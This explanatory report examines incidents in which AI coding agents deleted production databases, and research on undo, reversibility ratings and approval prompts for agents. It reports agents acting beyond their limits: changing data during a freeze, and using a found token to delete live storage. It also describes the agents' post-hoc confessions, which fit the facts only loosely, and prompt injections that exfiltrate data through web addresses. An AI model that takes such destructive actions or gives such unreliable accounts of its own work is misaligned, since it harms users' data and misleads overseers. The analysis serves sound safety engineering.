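Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Those 30 minutes were only the last part of the roughly two days PocketOS spent without its current data, mostly waiting to learn whether Railway could recover it.

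It remains unclear why the agent deleted production storage while working in staging. Aquino (2026) says in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in both environments. But the request identified the volume by ID, not name, so the shared name can be only part of the explanation.

### Four separate causes

| Cause | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
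| The model's decision | It changed data during a freeze | It chose deletion as the fix for a credential problem |
| Excessive access | Development and live use shared a database | A stored token could delete production storage |
| No enforced confirmation | The freeze was only an instruction | Railway's API deleted the volume on one request |
| Backups within reach | No, the rollback worked | Yes, the volume's backups went with it |

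Each deletion required all of the first three causes. The fourth mostly determined how bad the result was. Lemkin could restore his data himself once he tried, while Crane depended on Railway having a copy that he did not know about.

Crane's agent worked under written rules, including one against guessing, but he does not say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. An automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code might also have stopped the request.

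### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Both agents admitted guilt in dramatic terms. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and SFist (2025) quotes it calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had violated. Crane presents this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Like OpenClaw's reply to Yue, such an answer is only a plausible continuation of the conversation. The earlier messages and tool calls may still be in the model's prompt, so it can often report what it did, but it has no record of the computation that led to the command. A question that presupposes fault also makes a confession more likely. The word "panicked" describes why a person might have done the same thing, and nobody can verify that it applies to the model.

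The PocketOS agent's confession fit the facts only loosely. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but it had not run a git command. Although the spirit of the rule clearly covered deleting a database, the agent's statement that it had broken the rule does not show that the rule played any part in its decision.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of some details for this reason. Tom's Hardware attributes even the widely repeated number of lost Replit records to the agent's own admission. SaaStr later gave the same number, which makes it more credible.

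False statements can also persist after they are corrected. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, which covered Replit's repairs, still described a deletion "without warning or rollback".

Better evidence comes from logs and from the other systems involved. Railway confirmed the PocketOS request from its side and published the same command as Crane did. A log of the agent's tool calls could show which files it opened before it found the token and where it got the volume's ID. To find out whether data can be recovered, the owner should check the provider's documentation or try a restore on a separate copy rather than rely on what the agent says.

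Apologies of this kind have become common. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one. The agent said the database was destroyed and took the blame, and backups saved only part of the data.

### Separate environments

Using separate databases for development and production keeps damage an agent does in development from affecting production, but only if the agent has no way to reach production. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token let the agent act outside it.

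Replit announced separate development and production databases within days of Lemkin's posts. Its current guide, *Development and production databases*, says the agent can change the development database but can only read production, through a continuously updated copy. Software enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The agent can still examine real records to find a bug.

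The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, offers a test on a copy of production and waits for the user's approval. The user therefore reviews one set of changes at publication instead of every command, but has to understand what the removed column was for.

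Replit announced the new arrangement long before existing apps had moved to it. Under the old system, an app and its copy could share one database, and Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 2026. Its guide still explains how to check whether development and production share a database.

Replit also added a planning mode, in which a user can discuss the project without letting the agent change anything. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it was a true code freeze. The mode protects the code only while the user stays in it.

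### Limited credentials

Accounts of the PocketOS deletion conflict about the credential. Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) for his services. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything else, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power.

Railway disputes the last point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that users could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

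Crane and Railway agree on the most important facts, that the agent found a Railway token on disk and that the token could delete production storage. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, contradicts both companies directly involved by saying that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service.

A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused a request about a production volume. But Crane could not have used it to manage the domains of his live service, which required access to production. Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where they work but not which operations they allow, so a production token might also have been able to delete the volume. Crane wants tokens to be limited by operation too. Until a provider offers them, a developer can keep the token in a small program that sits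 in front of the API and accepts only requests to add or remove a domain.

The Daily WTF criticised Railway for its broad tokens and PocketOS for leaving one in its code. Coding agents routinely read files across a project, so they have access to any credential stored in those files, even if the task doesn't require it.

Railway now steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens, a fixed list of tools, and projects that the user selects in a browser. These limits apply only to requests made through the new connection, and an agent that finds an old token in a file can bypass it, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

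### Delayed deletion

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to undo. When someone deleted a volume on its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately.

The gap had already affected a customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a user asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as documented. Railway changed this only after Crane's post, which drew millions of views. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the API now has the same 48-hour delay, so that an "overeager agent" cannot destroy data with one request.

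Crane had asked for a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. A code sent to a person's phone would meet that requirement, but typing the volume's name, one of his suggestions, would not, because an agent can type it. However, developers also use the API in scripts that create and delete temporary volumes many times a day, and a person would have to approve each deletion. A delay lets those scripts run and leaves time to reverse a mistake, but it keeps unwanted data in storage for two more days.

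A 48-hour restore window would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane began getting many messages about failing systems almost immediately. It is less useful for an archive that nobody opens for weeks. If an agent deletes the archive on a Friday afternoon, the window may expire before anyone is back at work.

The 48-hour delay also covers only deleted volumes. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a volume learned that the delay does not apply when a volume is wiped. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had run a command that removes a whole group of tables inside the database. The volume remained in place, so there was no deleted volume to restore, and someone on the forum explained that the PocketOS safeguards did not apply.

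### Independent backups

PocketOS had recent backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the original data. Such backups help if a faulty update corrupts some records, but not if the whole volume is lost. Railway had disclosed this in *Volume Backups*, its earlier announcement of the feature, which answered a question about deleted volumes by saying that backups would not help.

The backup that PocketOS could restore by itself survived the deletion but was three months old. A useful backup has to be recent and out of the agent's reach. A rental firm that stores a nightly backup with another provider, under a password the agent cannot find, loses at most a day of bookings.

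All the data could be restored because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of events such as a fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups too.

Other customers may not get a similar rescue. In *Volume data loss*, a forum thread from September 2026, a customer with no backups configured asked whether Railway had any copy of a database whose tables were suddenly empty. Railway's automated support replied that the volume was healthy and that no automatic snapshots were available to restore the data.

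Railway's guide to its Postgres databases still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. It recommends also making a logical dump, a file that contains everything needed to rebuild the database and that the customer can store anywhere.

In May 2026 Railway added another recovery option, described in its *Point-in-Time Recovery*, which continuously sends a record of every database change to separate storage. A customer can then restore the database to its state a minute before an accident and lose far less data than with a nightly copy. The separate storage is still on Railway, so customers should check that no token within the agent's reach can delete it too.

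Rolling back a Replit project now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. This protects new data when someone only wants to undo a code change. But someone in Lemkin's position could run a rollback, find the records still missing and wrongly conclude that the agent was right. The production database has a separate restore process, which is limited to seven days of history on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

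### AI failure or access-control failure

Many developers saw nothing new in the PocketOS case. The company had left a powerful password in a file, relied on backups stored in the same place as the original data, and given software access to both. A faulty script or a hurried employee could have done the same damage. Abdelwahab makes a similar point, writing that Railway's API treated the request like any other authenticated command. The repairs also support this view, since Replit and Railway closed the gaps without changing the model.

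Crane's best reply is that the token had done no harm until an agent found it. A script written to manage domains would not respond to a login problem by searching unrelated files for a password and deleting a disk. Most companies have some permissions that are broader than necessary, but these usually cause no harm because employees have no reason to use them. An agent that improvises is much more likely to use one and cause an accident. Crane had also used what he considered the best model available and given it written safety rules. He still uses AI every day, but told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

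Both arguments are right about the cause, but the first is more useful for deciding what to fix. A better model may make such decisions less often, but nobody has published a rate for them, and two famous cases are not enough to estimate one. A commenter in jeremyccrane's Hacker News thread, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, argued that a model can produce any sequence of text regardless of its prompt, including one that destroys a database. Crane likewise wants providers to enforce limits in their tokens and APIs instead of relying on prompts alone.

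In its documentation, as Crane quotes it, Cursor promised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying production environments. If customers relax their own precautions because of such a promise, the vendor also shares responsibility for the result.

Cursor's response is harder to trace than Replit's or Railway's. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway announced its changes. Cursor launched its automated reviewer in June, but it is unclear whether the launch was related to the PocketOS deletion. Such a reviewer could have read "volumeDelete" in the agent's command, but it would have had to query Railway to learn that the ID belonged to the live database and not the staging copy.

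## STRATUS, UndoBench and agents that reverse their changes

Lemkin and Crane recovered their data because a service had kept a copy and a person went looking for it. Researchers have tried to build reversal into the agent's own software, so that the agent can undo a failed change by itself. Their designs borrow from database engineering, where programmers handled operations that stopped partway long before language models existed.

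### Sagas

A database normally groups changes into a transaction, in which either all of them take effect or none do. To guarantee this, it usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that runs for hours delays everyone else who needs them. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga. Each step takes effect and releases its locks as soon as it finishes.

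The programmer has to pair each step of a saga with a compensating transaction. If the saga fails after its third step, the system runs the compensating transactions for steps three, two and one, in that order. The system guarantees that the saga either finishes or compensates for every step it completed.

Garcia-Molina and Salem illustrate this with a customer who reserves seats on several flights. Suppose one flight has 80 reservations and the saga adds the 81st. Ten other people then book, which makes 91, before the saga fails on a later flight. Restoring the count to 80 would erase those ten people's bookings, so the compensation subtracts one instead and leaves 90.

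Compensation therefore works on shared data where rollback would do damage. But while the saga held the seat, another customer may have found the flight full and gone elsewhere.

### GoEx: acting first and judging the result

A programmer who writes a saga knows its steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the compensations have to be devised during the work. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GOEX* that the language model write them. Their system, GoEx, is a runtime, the software that carries out a model's actions.

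Patil and colleagues suggest letting the model act first and having a person judge the outcome, because people find it hard to predict what code will do by reading it but can often easily tell whether the result is what they wanted. They accept that this doesn't suit every task. Tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

Acting first is tolerable only if the person can undo a bad result or if the damage has a limit. GoEx handles undo differently depending on what the agent changes:

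- For requests to online services, GoEx looks in a table of known reversals, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it. If the table has no entry, the model writes a reversal, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". Developers who can't afford even one failure can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to those actions.
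- For databases and files, the user can choose between a reversal written by the model and a saved earlier version. GoEx tests the model's reversal in an isolated environment, but the model also writes the test, so one misunderstanding can spoil both. Saved versions are more reliable. With a database, however, GoEx keeps the transaction open until the user decides, which can make other users wait, and that is the problem sagas were meant to solve.

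Some actions can't be reversed. In Patil and colleagues' main example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. GoEx can only limit such damage in advance by restricting which accounts the agent can use. Its method is crude: it checks whether the user's request contains the name of the service. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often the model's reversals work.

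### How STRATUS repairs a cloud service

STRATUS uses undo when repairing online services that have broken down. Chen, Pan and colleagues (*STRATUS*, 2025) built it for Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running cloud software. An operator describes the desired state, such as three copies of a program with certain settings, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match. This makes many changes fairly easy to reverse, because software can save the old description and have Kubernetes return to it.

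STRATUS divides the work among four agents. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, but neither can change anything. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. An ordinary program with no language model decides which agent runs next.

One attempt at a repair goes as follows:

1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
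2. It runs up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack, a list from which the last item in is the first out. The entry holds the action and the earlier state of whatever it changed.
3. The mitigation agent compares the severity of the failure before and after the attempt.
4. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent works back through the stack and restores each saved state.

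The undo order is the same as in a saga, although restoring a saved state is rollback, not compensation. The undo agent follows the stack without reasoning, so it can't misjudge what to reverse.

Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

All three weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinite severity. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair starts at severity 12, rises to 18 while the agent moves work off a faulty machine, and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps it. In another, the agent stops a service, installs a bad version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Because the rule compares only the starting and final severity, the agent can use repairs that temporarily increase it.

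An attempt that leaves severity unchanged passes this rule without fixing anything. STRATUS therefore uses separate checks to decide when to stop. The original alert must have cleared, users' requests must succeed and the system's components must be healthy. If any check fails, STRATUS tries another plan, up to nine times.

### What the guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that no attempt leaves severity above its starting level, a property they call Transactional No-Regression. It holds because agents that only read the system don't change severity, a repair that is kept can't have raised it, and reversing a repair restores the earlier level.

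The result depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, each attempt has a limited length, and undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS enforces the first with a lock and the second with the 20-command limit. For the third, it either refuses any command that has no matching undo or substitutes a safer one. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

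Exact undo is still the weakest of the three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command. If a faulty repair makes a shop's software send customers the wrong invoices, restoring the old settings doesn't recall them.

The proof also assumes that only the agents can change the system. In practice, a second machine may fail during the repair, or an engineer may be working on the same service. The guarantee also doesn't cover what customers experience during an attempt. In the example of the bad version, the other agents see only a severity of 15 before the attempt and 15 after it, but anyone using the service in between experienced a severity of 30. Severity counts only what monitoring detects, so a repair that silently corrupted some records could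 appear harmless.

Refusing every action that lacks an undo can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Before each change, the software looked for a good way to reverse it and blocked the change if it found none. Average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks, while the scores of the two strongest models on the shop's tasks fell by more than half. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the losses may have been justified.

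### Repairs with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Both run small cloud applications, introduce a fault, such as a broken network port setting, and score whether the agent restores the service. All the results below use OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model.

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 repairs) | ITBench (18 repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
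| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Two other agents, ReAct and Flash, solved 23.1% and 38.5% of the AIOpsLab repairs. STRATUS also beat the benchmarks' own agents with two weaker models, though with Llama 3.3 on AIOpsLab it solved only three problems and the benchmark's agent solved two. STRATUS was slower and more expensive than the other agents because it kept trying. On AIOpsLab it averaged about 13.5 minutes, while the benchmark's agent averaged under four.

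STRATUS solved two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with one attempt, three when it could retry without undo, and nine when it could also undo its changes. Retrying without undo helped little because each new plan had to start from the mess the last one left.

On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed components made the fault disappear, so the agent rarely did damage that needed reversing. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from a team that includes several of the people behind STRATUS, treats this as a flaw in ITBench, because a restart can clear the alert without fixing the defect. The 50% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent makes real repairs, and ITBench is a poor test of undo.

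The main remaining evidence is the 13 AIOpsLab problems, where the score is sensitive to the setup. It fell to between 33.3% and 56.4% when Chen and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random.

Clark and colleagues retested STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 problems. It repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent they compared, and they attribute this to undoing and retrying. But Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's undo system, repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances like those in real systems, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%, possibly because a passing disturbance can set off an alert and make a good repair look like a failed one. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo, but it suggests that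 a stronger model can make up for much of what undo added with GPT-4o.

What an agent remembers after an undo also affects its next attempt. It may repeat the failed plan if it forgets everything, or believe a server has been restarted when the rollback reversed the restart if it remembers too much. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores an earlier state but keeps structured notes on what the agent learned, leaving out claims about its current situation. This raised average success on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points.

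Nearly all of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, found that support for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### The lost confirmation

STRATUS can inspect the system it is repairing, but many agents act on another company's system and learn what happened only from its reply. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested what agents do when that reply goes missing.

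In one example, an agent has to renew a subscription for 1,200. It sends the request, and the payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives and the agent receives a timeout error. It could get the same error if the request had never reached the service. If the agent tries again after the first charge went through, the customer pays 2,400 in total, and if it gives up when the first request never arrived, the subscription lapses.

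UndoBench contains 36 tasks in areas such as payments, databases and messaging, and 12 of them formed the final test. Each trial runs the same task twice from the same starting conditions. One run is normal, and in the other the software makes the change but withholds the confirmation. Comparing the two runs distinguishes agents that can't do the task from those that can but can't handle the missing confirmation.

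The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They completed the normal run in 83.54% of 2,880 trials. In the trials where they completed it, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.72% of the time. Recovery required reaching the goal without duplicating any change, so renewing a subscription but charging for it twice counted as a failure.

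The 46.72% is an average over three methods of recovery:

| Method | Recovered, where the normal run succeeded | Duplicated a change, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| EvoUndo, the researchers' own method | 43.89% | 51.67% |

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. With a key, the renewal goes like this:

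1. The agent's software attaches a key, say "renewal-7F3", to the request for 1,200.
2. The payment service charges the customer and stores the key with the result.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the agent sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key in its records, skips the charge and returns the stored result.

With keys, the customer pays once, and the agent doesn't need to know whether the first request arrived. In the subscription task, simple retry charged the customer twice in 60% of trials, while every trial with keys recovered. On an international wire transfer, keys raised recovery from 65% to 100%.

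All the protection comes from step 4. A service that ignores the key treats the second request as a new order and charges another 1,200. Only three of the 12 test tasks used a service that checked keys. Three more were safe for other reasons. For instance, a database may refuse to create the same table twice. The remaining six had no protection, and on five of them retrying duplicated the change every time, with or without a key. Keys therefore improved overall recovery by only about 11 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with just 12 tasks.

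UndoBench's software computes the key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so identical requests within a task get the same key. If a customer is owed two refunds of $40, the service may treat the second as a repeat and skip it. If the model writes "1200" the first time and "1200.00" on a retry, the key changes and the service may carry out the same request twice. It would be safer for the harness to create one key for each intended payment and reuse it for every retry.

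### Newer models and keys on every service

The small models might have been too weak to handle the fault, so Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The commercial models completed 79.20% of the normal runs. But with simple retry, Gemini recovered from 21.08% of the lost confirmations and GLM from 21.89%, about half the rate of the small models. Gemini duplicated a change in 65.62% of its trials. Keys raised the two models' combined recovery rate to 33.20%.

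The researchers then changed the services instead of the agents, making all 12 check keys. Recovery rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. The 21 remaining failures came from empty or invalid model output, which keys can't fix. The test services were simulations and each run contained only one fault, so a real system would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the same models had recovered only a third of the time before the change, so most of the problem was in the services.

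### EvoUndo and checking before a retry

EvoUndo, the researchers' own method, keeps a journal of the changes an agent has requested and consults it after a failure. It did barely better than simple retry, with 43.89% against 42.77% for the small models and 21.89% against 21.48% for the commercial ones, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Sah and colleagues point out that they tested a restricted version, which could not query the other service and had no ready-made reversing actions, so it usually fell back on retrying. The caveat is fair, but agents often face such restrictions when they use another company's service. The agent's own journal can show that it sent a request for 1,200, but only the payment service records whether the charge went through.

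In a fourth method, added after the main study, the agent checks whether the change went through before retrying. If the service shows the change, the agent doesn't repeat it, and if the agent can't tell, it stops. In one set of trials on the 12 tasks, the agent recovered every time it could do the normal task. The test favored this method because the change had always gone through, so stopping was always right. In the subscription example, a person would still have to find out whether the customer had paid.

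The best method also depends on when the fault occurs. When it occurred before any change, all four methods recovered in 77% to 79% of the cases the commercial models could otherwise solve, because a retry could not duplicate anything. When it occurred halfway through a multi-part change, simple retry, keys and EvoUndo never recovered. Checking first worked in 25.89% of cases, all in one task, which involved switching to a new version of a cloud service. In a task using Git, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no permitted way to clear it.

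UndoBench's comparison leaves out sagas, which were designed for half-finished changes, and restoring a saved state. The tasks came with no compensating actions, and an agent can't take a snapshot of another company's payment system. Despite its name, the benchmark mostly measures whether agents avoid repeating a change, and much less whether they can reverse one. A refund could compensate for the second charge of 1,200, but the agent would first have to discover that there had been two charges.

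## Reversibility Classes and the rating of actions

STRATUS refuses or replaces any command it cannot undo, which can leave a task unfinished. A milder approach rates each action in advance by how well someone could reverse it, and involves a person only when the rating is poor. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), from Two Much Labs in Singapore, proposes a five-level scale for this, called Reversibility Classes. It also provides a registry of rated tools and a program that applies the ratings.

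### The five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Saving a set of code changes in Git, which a further command can undo | Act, then notify a person |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which someone can later remove | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
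| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or an unpredictable amount of work | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No available method works | Sending a message to someone outside the organisation | Never act without a person's authorisation |

By default, the program prompts a person before any action rated R2, R3 or R4. It keeps the application's existing permission rules for R0 and R1, so an action rated R0 may still trigger a prompt.

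R1 has the strictest definition. An action belongs there only if three conditions hold:

- Someone saved the whole earlier state, or a version history holds it.
- The party responsible for the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion failed two of these conditions. Railway had a copy of the data, but Crane could not restore it himself, and rental firms were already working without their current bookings.

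Waghmare and Sufi put every deliberate message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because no backup helps once an outsider has read it. If a change merely triggers an automatic notification, they rate the change and disregard the notification. But the recipient may still act on the notification, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

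### How the details of a call change its class

A tool's effects can vary widely with its arguments, the details that the model fills in for each call. The registry gives each tool the class of its broadest effect, and written rules lower the class for narrow, recognisable uses. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview option that displays a proposed edit without changing the file. The rules lower the class of calls that use this option, while calls that edit the file keep the tool's higher class.

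A rule can lower a tool's class only if it positively identifies the use as safe. A database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something, so beginning with SELECT does not prove it is safe. If no rule matches, the tool keeps its higher class. A tool that the program has no information about gets R4.

An owner can also lower an action's class by preparing a way to undo the action. Before the agent edits a private file, other software saves a copy and confirms the save, and the program then treats the edit as R1. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. The program does not make the copy or check that it is complete. The owner cannot use this method to lower the class of a disclosure.

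Some differences that affect whether an action can be undone do not appear in the call's arguments. Closing a browser tab is the same call whatever the page contains. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a formatted editor.

### Shares of tools and shares of actions

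Waghmare and Sufi rate 62.1% of the registry's 536 tools R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. These are shares of tools, not of their uses, so the R4 figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible.

Suppose an agent has ten tools, and two of them, including the one that sends messages, are irreversible. In a day it makes 200 calls, of which 198 read or search and two send a message. Then 20% of its tools are irreversible, but only 1% of its actions are. If another agent with the same tools only sent messages, all of its actions would be irreversible.

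Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, also base a measure on tools. They sort tools into four classes: those that change nothing (which they call idempotent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. Their reversibility ratio is

ρ = tools that change nothing or are reversible ÷ all tools available for the task

They argue that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ) × n should be hard or impossible to undo. For the agent above, ρ is 0.8, so the formula predicts at least 40 such actions out of 200, but the agent took only two. The prediction holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least in proportion to their number.

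The classes proved more useful than the ratio when Zhai and colleagues tested agents on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, and changed the request partway through. One agent went back only as far as the earliest action that both conflicted with the new request and could not be exactly undone. A model judging the results gave this agent an average of 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 it gave an agent that restarted from the beginning. The first agent discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the agent that restarted.

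The quality score of the agent that went back fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 3.06 at 0.75 and 2.84 at 0.5, then rose slightly to 2.92 at 0.25. At the two lowest ratios, an agent that undid nothing and carried on with the new request did at least as well.

### Disagreement over the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, so its ratings need checking. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, declined to rate two for lack of evidence, and agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148. He rated 67 tools higher and six lower. Sufi had helped draft the registry and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so his review was not independent.

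The 51% agreement also reflects the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise agreement to about 74%. Most of that agreement comes from the two ends of the scale, where Sufi confirmed 28 of 34 R0 ratings and 30 of 34 R4 ratings.

Agreement nearly disappeared in the middle of the scale. He left only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class and moved the rest up. The ratings differed partly because of different assumptions about whether an outsider might notice a change and who would have to carry out the recovery. The shop's $40 refund, for example, is R2 if the shop can charge the customer again at a known cost, but R3 if an employee has to persuade her to pay. The program passed all 738 of its rule checks, but that does not settle such questions, because the researchers derived the expected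 answers from the same rules.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many tools already carry simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four yes-or-no hints. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, these indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. An application should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice, and reaches outside systems. It should also distrust hints from unfamiliar or untrusted suppliers, because a supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

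Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them, and the result differed from the registry for 118 tools (24.5%). For 61 tools, the difference changed whether a person would be asked. Using the hints added 41 prompts that were unnecessary under the registry's ratings and left out 20 that were required. Ten tools rated irreversible in the registry were labelled read-only. The comparison cannot show which rating is right, because the registry's own ratings are unsettled. But the hints cannot express compensation, so every comparable R2 tool ended up in another class.

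The labels are also fixed, although the effect of a call depends on its arguments. A Model Context Protocol interest group is discussing whether labels should be able to change between calls. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the revisions made in July, none of which affect the labels.

Better labels would achieve little in most current applications. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that run agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls, and in 39 a "destructive" label had no effect. The paper also paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, lowered this to 47.5%.

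If every application asked the user unless a label marked the tool as safe, the 60.7% would fall to 5.4%. However, among tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and needless prompts like these lead to approval fatigue.

### The replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied their program to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two existing benchmarks to find out how often it would interrupt people. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Prompt injections were present in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were normal.

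The program's ratings also depend on what the agent did earlier in a run. Once the agent has read any data, a check called the session guard raises the rating to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the request transmits the page's address and an attacker can get the agent to put private data in that address.

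The researchers could link 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a specific action. The table shows how many of these actions each policy would have paused for confirmation.

| Policy | Attack actions covered, of 29 | Approval requests in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
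| The same, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The full program covered all 29 actions with only nine more requests than the simple rule of asking before every change. Its better coverage came entirely from how it treated web visits. Without that treatment, it covered the same number of actions as the simple rule and made four fewer requests. The replay did not test a simple rule with the same check on web visits, and such a rule might have done just as well without any classes.

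Requests increased only slightly overall, but in the 21 normal runs that involved workplace chat they rose from 34 to 47. All 11 of the additional attack actions also came from chat tasks. A company whose agents mostly read chat messages and open links would therefore notice both the protection and the extra prompts.

Saving copies in advance removed only one approval request from the normal runs, because only one file change in them qualified. The recordings also cannot show how people would have responded to the requests. An attack action counts as covered if the program would have asked someone to approve it, and in Anthropic's experiment people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

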